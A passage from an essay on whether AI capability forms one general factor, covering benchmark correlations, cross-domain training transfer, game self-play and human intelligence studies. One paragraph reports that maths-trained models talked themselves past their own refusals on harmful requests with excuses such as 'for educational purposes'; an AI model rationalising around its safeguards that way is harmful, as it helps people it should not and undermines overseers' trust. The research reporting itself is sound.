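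The tests were also becoming too easy. Once most models score over 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, which lowers the benchmark's correlation with other tests. In Zhu's much larger sample, from nearly two years after the first reasoning models, the first component still explained 79% of the variance, although that sample covered different tests and a longer period than Krakauer's last one.

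Krakauer also looked for specialisation that the general factor might hide. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, with an average of −0.24. That average would be about the same whether or not models had to give up one ability to gain another, so it is not evidence of such trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's average score. The five remaining values for each model must then add up to about zero. If these values vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, the average correlation between benchmarks has to be about −1/4.

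Scores on competition maths still correlated with scores on difficult science questions, at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on writing short programs, at 0.53. This suggests that the models have some narrower abilities, much like those in people, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Similar models and familiar tests

Most language models learn from largely the same text, much of it from the internet. As a result, they tend to know the same things and have the same gaps, and they may differ mainly in how much they have learned. We would therefore expect a strong general factor among them, but it might not extend to an AI that had learned from something else, such as years of controlling a robot.

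These studies also leave out nearly all narrow AI systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could do nothing else, so it has no scores on tests of history or programming. If researchers gave it a zero on those tests and added a Go test, the positive correlations would weaken. The general factor therefore describes models that companies have built to be general. Epoch says that even some language models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their speciality.

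Another problem is that companies know which benchmarks their customers pay attention to and can train models on similar problems. Sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem changed models' scores a great deal. Training for tests might raise or lower the correlations between scores. A company that prepares its model for all the famous tests will raise those scores together, while one that prepares for a single test will weaken that test's correlation with the others.

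A good check would be to see whether the general factor still predicted scores on an unusual test that no company had prepared for. Epoch suggests this, but points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. One of its newer tests comes close. It uses a complex board game to measure whether models improve at a hard task with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that they struggled to improve.

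Most of the benchmarks in these studies are exam questions, maths problems, programming tasks and jobs done on a computer. These are fairly close to two of the superpowers in Bostrom's argument about dangerous AI, hacking and technology research, but they have much less to do with social manipulation or with strategy against intelligent opponents. We can't assume that a factor found in these benchmarks extends to manipulation and strategy.

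### Strong correlations can hide an uneven profile

Suppose three models and a group of human experts take two tests, with these invented scores:

| | Abstract puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 75% |
| Model B | 40% | 85% |
| Model C | 60% | 95% |
| Human experts | 90% | 70% |

Across the three models, the correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is better than the experts at science questions and worse at puzzles. A correlation depends on how scores differ from the average on each test, so it would be the same if every model had scored 30 points higher on the puzzles. Researchers have to give people the same tests to find out whether a model's abilities are equally strong by human standards.

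An extension of Epoch's index, with data up to the end of August 2026, does this for nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. It uses four scales, because a single one can't fit both people and machines. Most people get nearly everything right on some visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. These were the results for the best models:

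| Scale | Typical tests | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, advanced maths | Above every human level |
| Abstract puzzles | Finding the rule behind a visual pattern | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Long tasks on a computer | Software engineering, freelance projects | About equal to skilled generalists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Common sense, simple science | Unknown, as nobody had tested the newest models |

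On one set of biology questions, the best model got 87.5% right and experts got 60.5%. Every model since 2023 is above all the human levels on the science scale, though the 2023 models were not better scientists than the experts. Tests like these reward remembering facts from an entire field, while a working scientist may need only a small part of those facts.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, or about six for each model or group of people. That was too few to determine four scales, so the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs of the calculation gave a different answer, in which the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles and much closer to the top human levels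 on long tasks. Both answers fitted the scores equally well.

In all ten runs, models performed unevenly. They were far ahead on science questions but behind experts on puzzles. The gap on puzzles may not last. If the trend continued, the best models would match experts by spring 2027. Companies have also released stronger models since the data ended.

Haznitrama and colleagues found uneven performance within a single task. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models and for small groups of people. People got about 81% of Raven's matrices right when the problems were shown as pictures, but about 44% when they were shown as rows of symbols. The models generally did better with text.

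In another test, people and AI models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and they were almost perfect when they had a written record. The models had this record from the start, but several still did badly when they had to work from a picture. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with the picture alone and 0.99 with both picture and text, although the text contained no new information.

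The models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices also hardly correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). But even with all ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence against a general factor. The models are also about a year old or older, and newer ones may be better at interpreting pictures.

People could make up for a weakness like this by describing the picture in words. An inability to learn from experience would be a bigger handicap, because the model would keep making the same mistakes in any task new to it.

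### How big is a lead?

The comparisons so far have mostly been about which of two systems is better. The argument about superintelligence also depends on how much better one is, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a persuasive case that nobody can measure this. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better, because with ten harder questions the scores might have been 3 and 0.

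A 10-point rise on Epoch's index is supposed to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on a test takes half as much progress as going from 50% to 88%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models is more reliable, and their ranks, from worst to best, correlate with their index values at about 0.97.

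METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more natural unit, minutes. It times people on a range of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. This time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

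That is hard to believe, and counting doublings gives a more sensible picture. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is about 1.3 doublings, whereas going from two seconds to 293 minutes is about 13. One reason to prefer doublings is that the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. But this is still a choice of scale, and someone who cared about how much paid work a model could do might reasonably choose minutes.

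The choice affects which parts of Chalmers's argument we can test. Strict tracking is a claim about ratios. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch's scale, but their ratio is meaningless because Epoch chose both numbers for convenience. So nobody can currently check whether strict tracking holds for AI models' general capability. Loose tracking depends mainly on order, so benchmark scores can provide some evidence about it, at least among existing models.

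The chance of winning is a meaningful unit for measuring ability in a contest. If a chess program wins three games for every one it loses against a certain opponent, its odds against that opponent are 3 to 1, whatever scale we use for chess ability. But we can't convert those odds into the odds of winning at poker or getting the better of someone in a negotiation.

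## When an AI is trained on one skill, what else improves?

Researchers can test this directly by training a model on one subject and comparing its scores on other subjects before and after. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question, because scores would look much the same in two different scenarios that Epoch AI describes.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, so it gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

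The two worlds differ in how training a model only on maths would affect its programming. Suppose that training on programming would raise its programming score by 20 points. In the deep world, a comparable amount of maths training should also raise that score by about 20 points. In the contingent world, it should leave the score unchanged, or even lower it by disrupting what the model had already learned. Real models could fall anywhere in between, and dividing the programming gain from maths training by the gain from programming training gives a rough idea of where.

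### Two ways to teach a model mathematics

Most of these experiments start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions. Researchers then train it in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely.

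In the usual version of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a right answer earns 1 and two of eight attempts are right, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

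Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried both methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained both versions on the same maths problems and nothing else. The version trained by reinforcement learning improved at nearly everything, while the one trained by imitation got much worse at tasks outside maths and science. More than 20 existing models showed a similar pattern.

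In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that experiments like this had stopped training the imitators too early. They trained the same base model for eight passes through about 20,000 long maths solutions. After one pass, they too found small gains or losses outside maths. With more training, scores on several other tests dipped, recovered and then passed their original level.

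The table gives the changes in percentage points for the two imitators and the model trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Imitation (Huan) | Reinforcement learning (Huan) | Longer imitation (Ren) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | +39.0 | +42.7 | +51.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +13.3 | +15.1 | +19.2 |
| Programming | −7.8 | +10.9 | +17.6 |
| Following instructions | −26.9 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
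| Spotting false statements | −33.4 | +5.0 | +18.1 |

So the same base model, trained only on maths, can become much better or much worse at other things. The worst result is probably misleading. The first imitator got only 2.3% on spotting false statements, where guessing should get about half right, so it probably wasn't answering in the required format.

How well imitation carries over depends on the training data and the size of the model. When Ren and colleagues trained a model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the good solutions, while one with 14 billion gained on almost every test. Leading models are far larger, so they may transfer more, but a trend that stops at 14 billion parameters can't establish that. Lin and Zhang (2025), in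 *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that imitation could match or beat reinforcement learning if the prompts were varied and the examples included worked reasoning.

To find out what carries over, Ren and colleagues replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contained a lot of trial and error but little mathematical knowledge. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. It also gained 6.3 points in programming and 8.9 in science, though it lost 2.9 in following instructions. It had apparently learned habits, such as checking an answer or abandoning an approach that fails, that help with many kinds of problem. No brain-training program has done anything like this for people. But InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, gained less than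 a point on MATH500 from the same games. Knowing how to search for a solution may not help a model much if it doesn't know enough maths.

After training on the long maths solutions, models also became more likely to help with harmful requests. They often began with a warning, then reasoned their way to an excuse for answering, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". Excuses of this kind appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 6% before training and 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusal.

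### Why imitation can erase other skills

According to *RL's Razor* (2025), how much a model forgets depends on how far its outputs on the new task drift from the base model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate this, we multiply the new share of each kind of output by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old share, then add up the results.

Suppose a base model solves a certain type of problem by its own method 30% of the time and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. The drift is

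0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.8.

Another copy of the model imitates a teacher's method, which it would have used only once in a thousand attempts, until it uses it 90% of the time. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9.

Both copies now solve 90% of the problems, but the imitator has moved about seven times as far from where it started. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference in their models. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected its use of many words unrelated to the task.

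The protection seems to come from training a model on its own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that imitation also causes much less forgetting if the model generates the examples itself and researchers refresh them as it learns. So when a model gets worse at programming after training on maths, the two skills don't necessarily conflict, and a different training method might have taught it the same maths without harming its programming.

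### Some subjects gain from almost anything

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model of the same family, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. They then tested each version on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. These were the gains in points:

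| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The numbers within each column would be about equal in the deep world, while in the contingent world only training on the tested subject would help. Maths looks deep, since training on other subjects brought 71 to 94% of the gain that maths training did. Logic and puzzles look contingent, with only 5 to 17% by the same measure. Science is in between, at 33 to 68%.

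In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across six subjects, using models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models readily improved at maths, programming and science after training on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output. The researchers think this is because the base models had already seen far more maths, programming and science in the text they learned from.

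They also found a clear case of harm. When they trained a model on mostly hard maths problems instead of a mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on competition maths but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test.

The order of training can also matter. In separate tests, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. If it then studied maths, its score fell to 25.4%. If it studied maths first and science second, it scored 40.8%. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation, but it still causes some.

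### Right answers in the wrong place

Some of these gains are suspicious. The science questions in the table above have four options, so guessing should get 25% right, yet the base model started at about 10%. After maths training it scored 19.6%, which is 9 points higher but still worse than guessing. It had probably learned to write more of its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

The same doubt applies to the maths scores. The base model started at about 40% on MATH500, but *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.4% for the same untrained model on the same test. Differences in how researchers ask the questions and read the answers can evidently change a score by more than the gains they are trying to measure.

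*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect in four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a version of it trained on maths by reinforcement learning. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a marked box. When asked about a runner's speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that checked only boxes marked only the trained model's answer as correct.

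On general-knowledge and science questions, ordinary scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that could also find them in the text, the gain was 4.0 points, so about 82% of the apparent transfer was a change in where the models wrote their answers. But for the one larger pair of models that could be compared, with 32 billion parameters, this effect accounted for only about 2% of the gain. That base model already put its answers in boxes when asked. Lyu also used different prompts from the original developers, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to their published results.

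Losses can be misleading for the same reason. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base Qwen2.5-7B model on Countdown, a number game, and its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. The same training lowered the average of a version that had already learned to follow instructions only from 72.9% to 70.5%. It seems unlikely that a number game would destroy one model's knowledge of programming and barely affect the other's. The base model may instead have learned to answer every question as if it were a Countdown puzzle.

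Training on programming gave a similar split. The base model's MATH500 score fell by 5.6 points, while the instruction-following version's rose by 3. Li and colleagues found that inconsistent formatting in the base model's outputs was interfering with its answers.

### Abilities the model already had

Training may improve a model's performance without giving it a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has or can also add new ones. A common test is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem, and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the base model solves about as many problems as the trained one, training has mainly taught the model to find solutions in fewer attempts.

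Cheng and colleagues got different results on maths and logic puzzles. On competition maths, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts at each problem. On zebra puzzles, where a solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, the trained models could solve problems that the base models seemed unable to solve. Such puzzles are probably much rarer than maths in the text that base models learn from.

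There is more direct evidence that a model already has some abilities that only need to be drawn out. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Ten faulty solutions could not have taught the model much mathematics, so it must have had most of that ability beforehand.

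Training on logic problems may improve a model's maths scores by getting it to use maths it had already learned from the internet. Almost any reasoning task could then have the same effect. This kind of transfer takes little training, but it should stop once the model is using most of what it knows.

### What games teach a language model

Results from games fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although this training included no such problems. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%. The researchers think the model learned habits that are also useful in maths. Late in training, it worked through the possible cases one by one in 72% of the games they analysed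 and 71% of the maths solutions.

But a model that had already been trained heavily in reasoning gained only 1.4 points from the same games. If poker taught a general skill that maths training doesn't, that model should have gained more.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to invent 26 games in addition to the three original ones. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a much larger model playing all 29 games, then had Qwen play against itself. Its average score on 13 tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after the imitation, and to 64.9% after the self-play.

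Their comparisons suggest that the games mattered less than the larger model's reasoning. Training the smaller model to imitate the same amount of the larger model's work on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%, almost as much as the games did. When it imitated only the larger model's game moves, without the reasoning, it scored 28.8%, far below where it had started. So learning to put answers in the right place can't explain the gain, though this comparison is not quite fair, because a model that learns to answer without thinking would do badly for that reason alone.

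Training on a wider variety of games improved results. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average was 59.1% after training on 4 families of games and 63.5% after training on 23. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that training on several games beat training on one in six of nine tests. For models that act as agents, for example by using software, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training environments that contain more information and require more planning. But if broad training is what produces broad skill, these results are about as easy to explain in the contingent world as in the deep one.

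### AlphaGo and the internet

AlphaGo also became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but its skill stayed narrow. Its input was a board position and its output was a move, so it couldn't read a maths problem.

The language model that got better at maths by playing poker was far less impressive at its game than AlphaGo was at Go. Unlike AlphaGo, it had first learned from an enormous amount of text. Self-play on a narrow game can evidently improve a broad system in many ways, but AlphaGo is good evidence that it doesn't make a narrow system broad.

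Developers also trained large models on what sounds like a single narrow skill, predicting the next word of text from web pages. The models improved at many language tasks at once and overtook programs that specialists had built for each one. Epoch AI cites this as a time when AI looked more like the deep world.

A language model's wide range of skills could also come from the variety of its training data. To predict the next word of a recipe, a proof or a court judgment, a model has to learn something about cooking, mathematics or law. The internet also contains many translations, summaries and answers to questions. A model trained on all of this practises thousands of skills, even though its only objective is to predict the next word, so its range doesn't show that practising one skill improved another.

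### Can developers simply buy every skill?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence. As Krakauer summarises the argument, developers can produce skill with enough training data, even if the system has no general capacity to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, someone who plays a new game well after ten rounds is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million, even if the program then wins every time.

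Most transfer experiments measure how well a model does on a new subject without practice, whereas Chollet's idea is about how much practice it needs. Suppose a model needed 1,000 examples to learn a type of puzzle before it studied maths and only 100 afterwards. Maths would have made it a much better learner, even if its first attempts at the puzzle were no better than before.

The experiments on training order come closest to testing this. Yang and colleagues compared models trained directly on a subject with models trained on another subject first, for all twelve ordered pairs of four subjects. Training on another subject first changed the final score by between −7.6 and +2.5 points, and lowered it by about 1 point on average. These results show no sign that training on one subject made the model better at learning the next. But the researchers compared final scores rather than speed of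 learning, and used only one small model.

A system trained on enough subjects may not need much transfer. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many skills developers can train directly, given enough data and computing power. In the contingent world, progress would depend on developers continuing to pay for each improvement, but it could still be very broad. Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this: their model trained on all six subjects at once did about as well on each as models that specialised in it, and sometimes better.

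As with Hanson's many tools, hacking, persuasion and planning could make a machine dangerous even if it had learned each of them separately.

Still, developers can't train a system on everything. Real tasks combine skills, and 100 skills can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Nobody could prepare examples of every combination, so the system would have to use skills together in ways it had never practised. It would also meet situations for which no examples exist, such as a war fought with a newly invented weapon. A system that learned quickly from a few cases would have an advantage in such situations over one that had learned all its skills in advance.

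## Does individual intelligence explain human power?

Many animals are stronger than humans, but in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes our dominant position to abilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. The survival of gorillas now depends more on what people decide than on anything gorillas do. A machine far cleverer than people could put humanity in the same position.

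The comparison between humans and gorillas is only a single case, though it makes gaining power through ability look easy. Humans also have language, thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and cooperation among millions of strangers, which gorillas lack. If human power comes mainly from these, a machine could be cleverer than any person and still have little power.

### A genius in the Stone Age

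In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Nearly all the intelligence behind Bob's power is other people's, who made discoveries and passed them on. Bob also benefits from better cooperation. Alice might trade at an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and the internet.

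The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in *The Secret of Our Success*, partly with stories of lost explorers. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo, but apparently didn't prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did to make it a safer staple. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

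Grace concludes that a human-level mind can do almost nothing by itself. Even in a modern society, geniuses live much like everyone else. Someone twice as clever as their neighbours doesn't get a phone twice as good. They may earn more and buy a larger share of the same goods, but the whole society produces those goods.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), gives the brain even less credit. He argues that humans also needed upright walking, skilful hands and vocal cords to become powerful, and that a clever head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a great deal but sums up countless separate activities. He accepts that differences in IQ matter in many situations, but not that they measure fitness to rule. His example is John von Neumann, a mathematical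 genius who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately. Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to take over the world.

Bostrom's account is compatible with much of this. He argues that a slight mental advantage let humans develop language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage grew as each generation built on the last. Gorillas also have hands and have had just as long to build up a culture, so a difference between human and gorilla minds is an obvious candidate for why they didn't. The disagreement is over which mental ability made the difference, and whether having more of it would help a mind that already has access to human culture.

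### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of what makes human minds distinctive. If humans simply have more general intelligence, preschool children should beat apes at every kind of task, but if humans have a special talent for learning from one another, the children should be ahead only on social tasks.

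The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, communicating with gestures, or copying a solution that an experimenter had just demonstrated. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

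| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones, as the second explanation predicts. The averages are correct, but each depends heavily on a single task.

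Learning by watching makes up a third of the social average, although it was tested in only three trials. It contributes about 25 of the 38 points by which children beat chimpanzees. Without it, children would still lead by about 69% to 49%.

The tie on physical tasks depends on a single trial in which the children and apes could use a stick to pull in a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Without that trial, children lead 80% to 63% on the causal tasks and about 73% to 67% on physical tasks overall. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on the other causal tasks and suggest that the distinctive human ability might instead be understanding hidden causes, which would include other people's thoughts.

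The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compares fairly mature apes with humans whose brains were still growing. Adult humans are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Culture surely explains part of that difference, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

The tests may also miss some real differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the tests hardly distinguish apes from monkeys, a tie between apes and toddlers is weaker evidence that they reason equally well.

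The large gap in learning from others is harder to dismiss, and it supports both sides of the argument. Learning from others is a mental ability, so human power may depend on human minds. But it only helps someone who has others to learn from, and it isn't what people usually mean by genius.

### Cleverness at work

People in the same society share most of its culture, so we can compare them to see how much difference extra ability makes. For many years, psychologists put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The true figure may be less than half that.

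The dispute is mainly about range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, because nearly all of them are tall. In the same way, if a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees will have similar scores, and the correlation between their scores and their performance will be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. Let *r* be the correlation among applicants and *u* the spread of employees' scores divided by the spread of applicants' scores. If the company hires by test score alone, the correlation among its employees is

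*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

If *r* is 0.5 and *u* is two-thirds, the correlation among employees is 0.36. Researchers who know *u* can work backwards from 0.36 to 0.5. But if the company had hired people without looking at their scores, the spread would not have shrunk. The correct figure would then be 0.36, and correcting it to 0.5 would overstate the correlation.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that psychologists had been making this mistake for decades. They explain it in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Estimates of *u* come from studies that test applicants and follow the ones who get the job. About 80% of studies instead test people who already work there, most of whom were hired on some other basis. Applying the same large correction to both kinds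 of study gave an estimate of 0.51, while the revised estimate was 0.31.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. The last column of the table gives the results of the earlier bell-curve formula for pairs of workers.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
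|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* | 0.22 | 57% |

Critics think Sackett and colleagues have gone too far. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, note that *u* tends to be around 0.7 for ability tests and 0.9 for personality tests, so ability tests need more correction. They also cite older reviews in which studies of applicants and studies of existing employees found similar correlations. If range restriction were severe in only one kind of study, the correlations should have differed. Sackett and colleagues answer in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correction when researchers have the information to do it, but most studies of existing employees don't say how those people got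 their jobs.

How performance is measured may matter even more than the correction. Most of these studies rely on supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed older data that included hands-on tests, in which people perform parts of their job while someone scores them. Without correction for range restriction, ability correlated at 0.49 with the hands-on tests but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues reply that a soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner will try hard, whereas performance over a whole year also depends on effort.

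Both sides could be right, because the ratings and the tests measure different things. The hands-on tests are probably the better guide to whether clever people do better work. But supervisors help decide who gets a raise or a promotion, so their opinions, fair or not, affect how much power a worker gains. On these figures, ability improves people's work more than it improves their supervisors' opinions of them.

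*A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) compared 649 correlations from four periods. At the extremes, the share of variance in performance explained by ability fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to a drop in the correlation from 0.65 to 0.16. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to education. When employers demand a degree, less able people are less likely to apply, so the applicants differ less in ability. Ability might then matter a great deal for getting into a profession but hardly at all for doing better than one's colleagues in it. The dispute continues, and several of the critics jointly wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

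### Income and high office

Nearly all Swedish men of certain generations took an ability test for compulsory military service, usually at about 18. Researchers can compare these scores with how the men's lives turned out, and a successful career can't have raised a score recorded before it began.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages and cognitive test scores of 59,000 men. Average scores rose clearly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

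An average IQ of 115 among the very rich is about what a moderate correlation between ability and income would predict. If the correlation is 0.4 and income is rescaled to follow a bell curve, the top 1% of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in income, so their ability should average 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. It is more surprising that average scores stop rising with income among high earners. With the same correlation, scores should keep rising all the way to the top, since a man at exactly the 90th percentile of income should be only about 0.5 standard deviations above average in ability.

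The apparent plateau in earnings at high ability may not be real. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the link between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or the ability of high earners. Even if the plateau is real, extra ability could still help people get rich, since some of the most able people may have become mathematicians because they preferred mathematics to money.

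Chief executives have more direct power over other people. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the military data to study nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. It combined cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability, such as fitness for leadership, into one measure. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on this measure. Compared with people in other highly skilled professions, chief executives stood out most in noncognitive ability.

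Of a million men, 50,000 are in the top 5%, and very few of them can run a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits are apparently necessary but not sufficient. In an earlier version of the study (2014), they calculated that chief executives of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the three traits explained less than a quarter of the pay gap between chief executives and the population. Among chief executives alone, the traits correlated only weakly with pay and company size. We should expect this partly because of range restriction, as with the basketball players.

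Political office seems to follow a similar pattern. Grace notes that elected representatives score only slightly higher than the public on average. Linköping University (2023) reports that in the Swedish income study, cognitive ability didn't explain the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar professions.

Social barriers can distort all these figures in either direction. A rich family can get a mediocre son a good job, which weakens the link between ability and income. It can also pay for a better education, which raises both his test score and his salary and makes the link look stronger than it is. A barrier can also make ability almost useless. The Swedish data leave out women, but in 1900 the law barred even a brilliant Swedish woman from becoming a member of parliament.

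### Are people too similar to tell us much?

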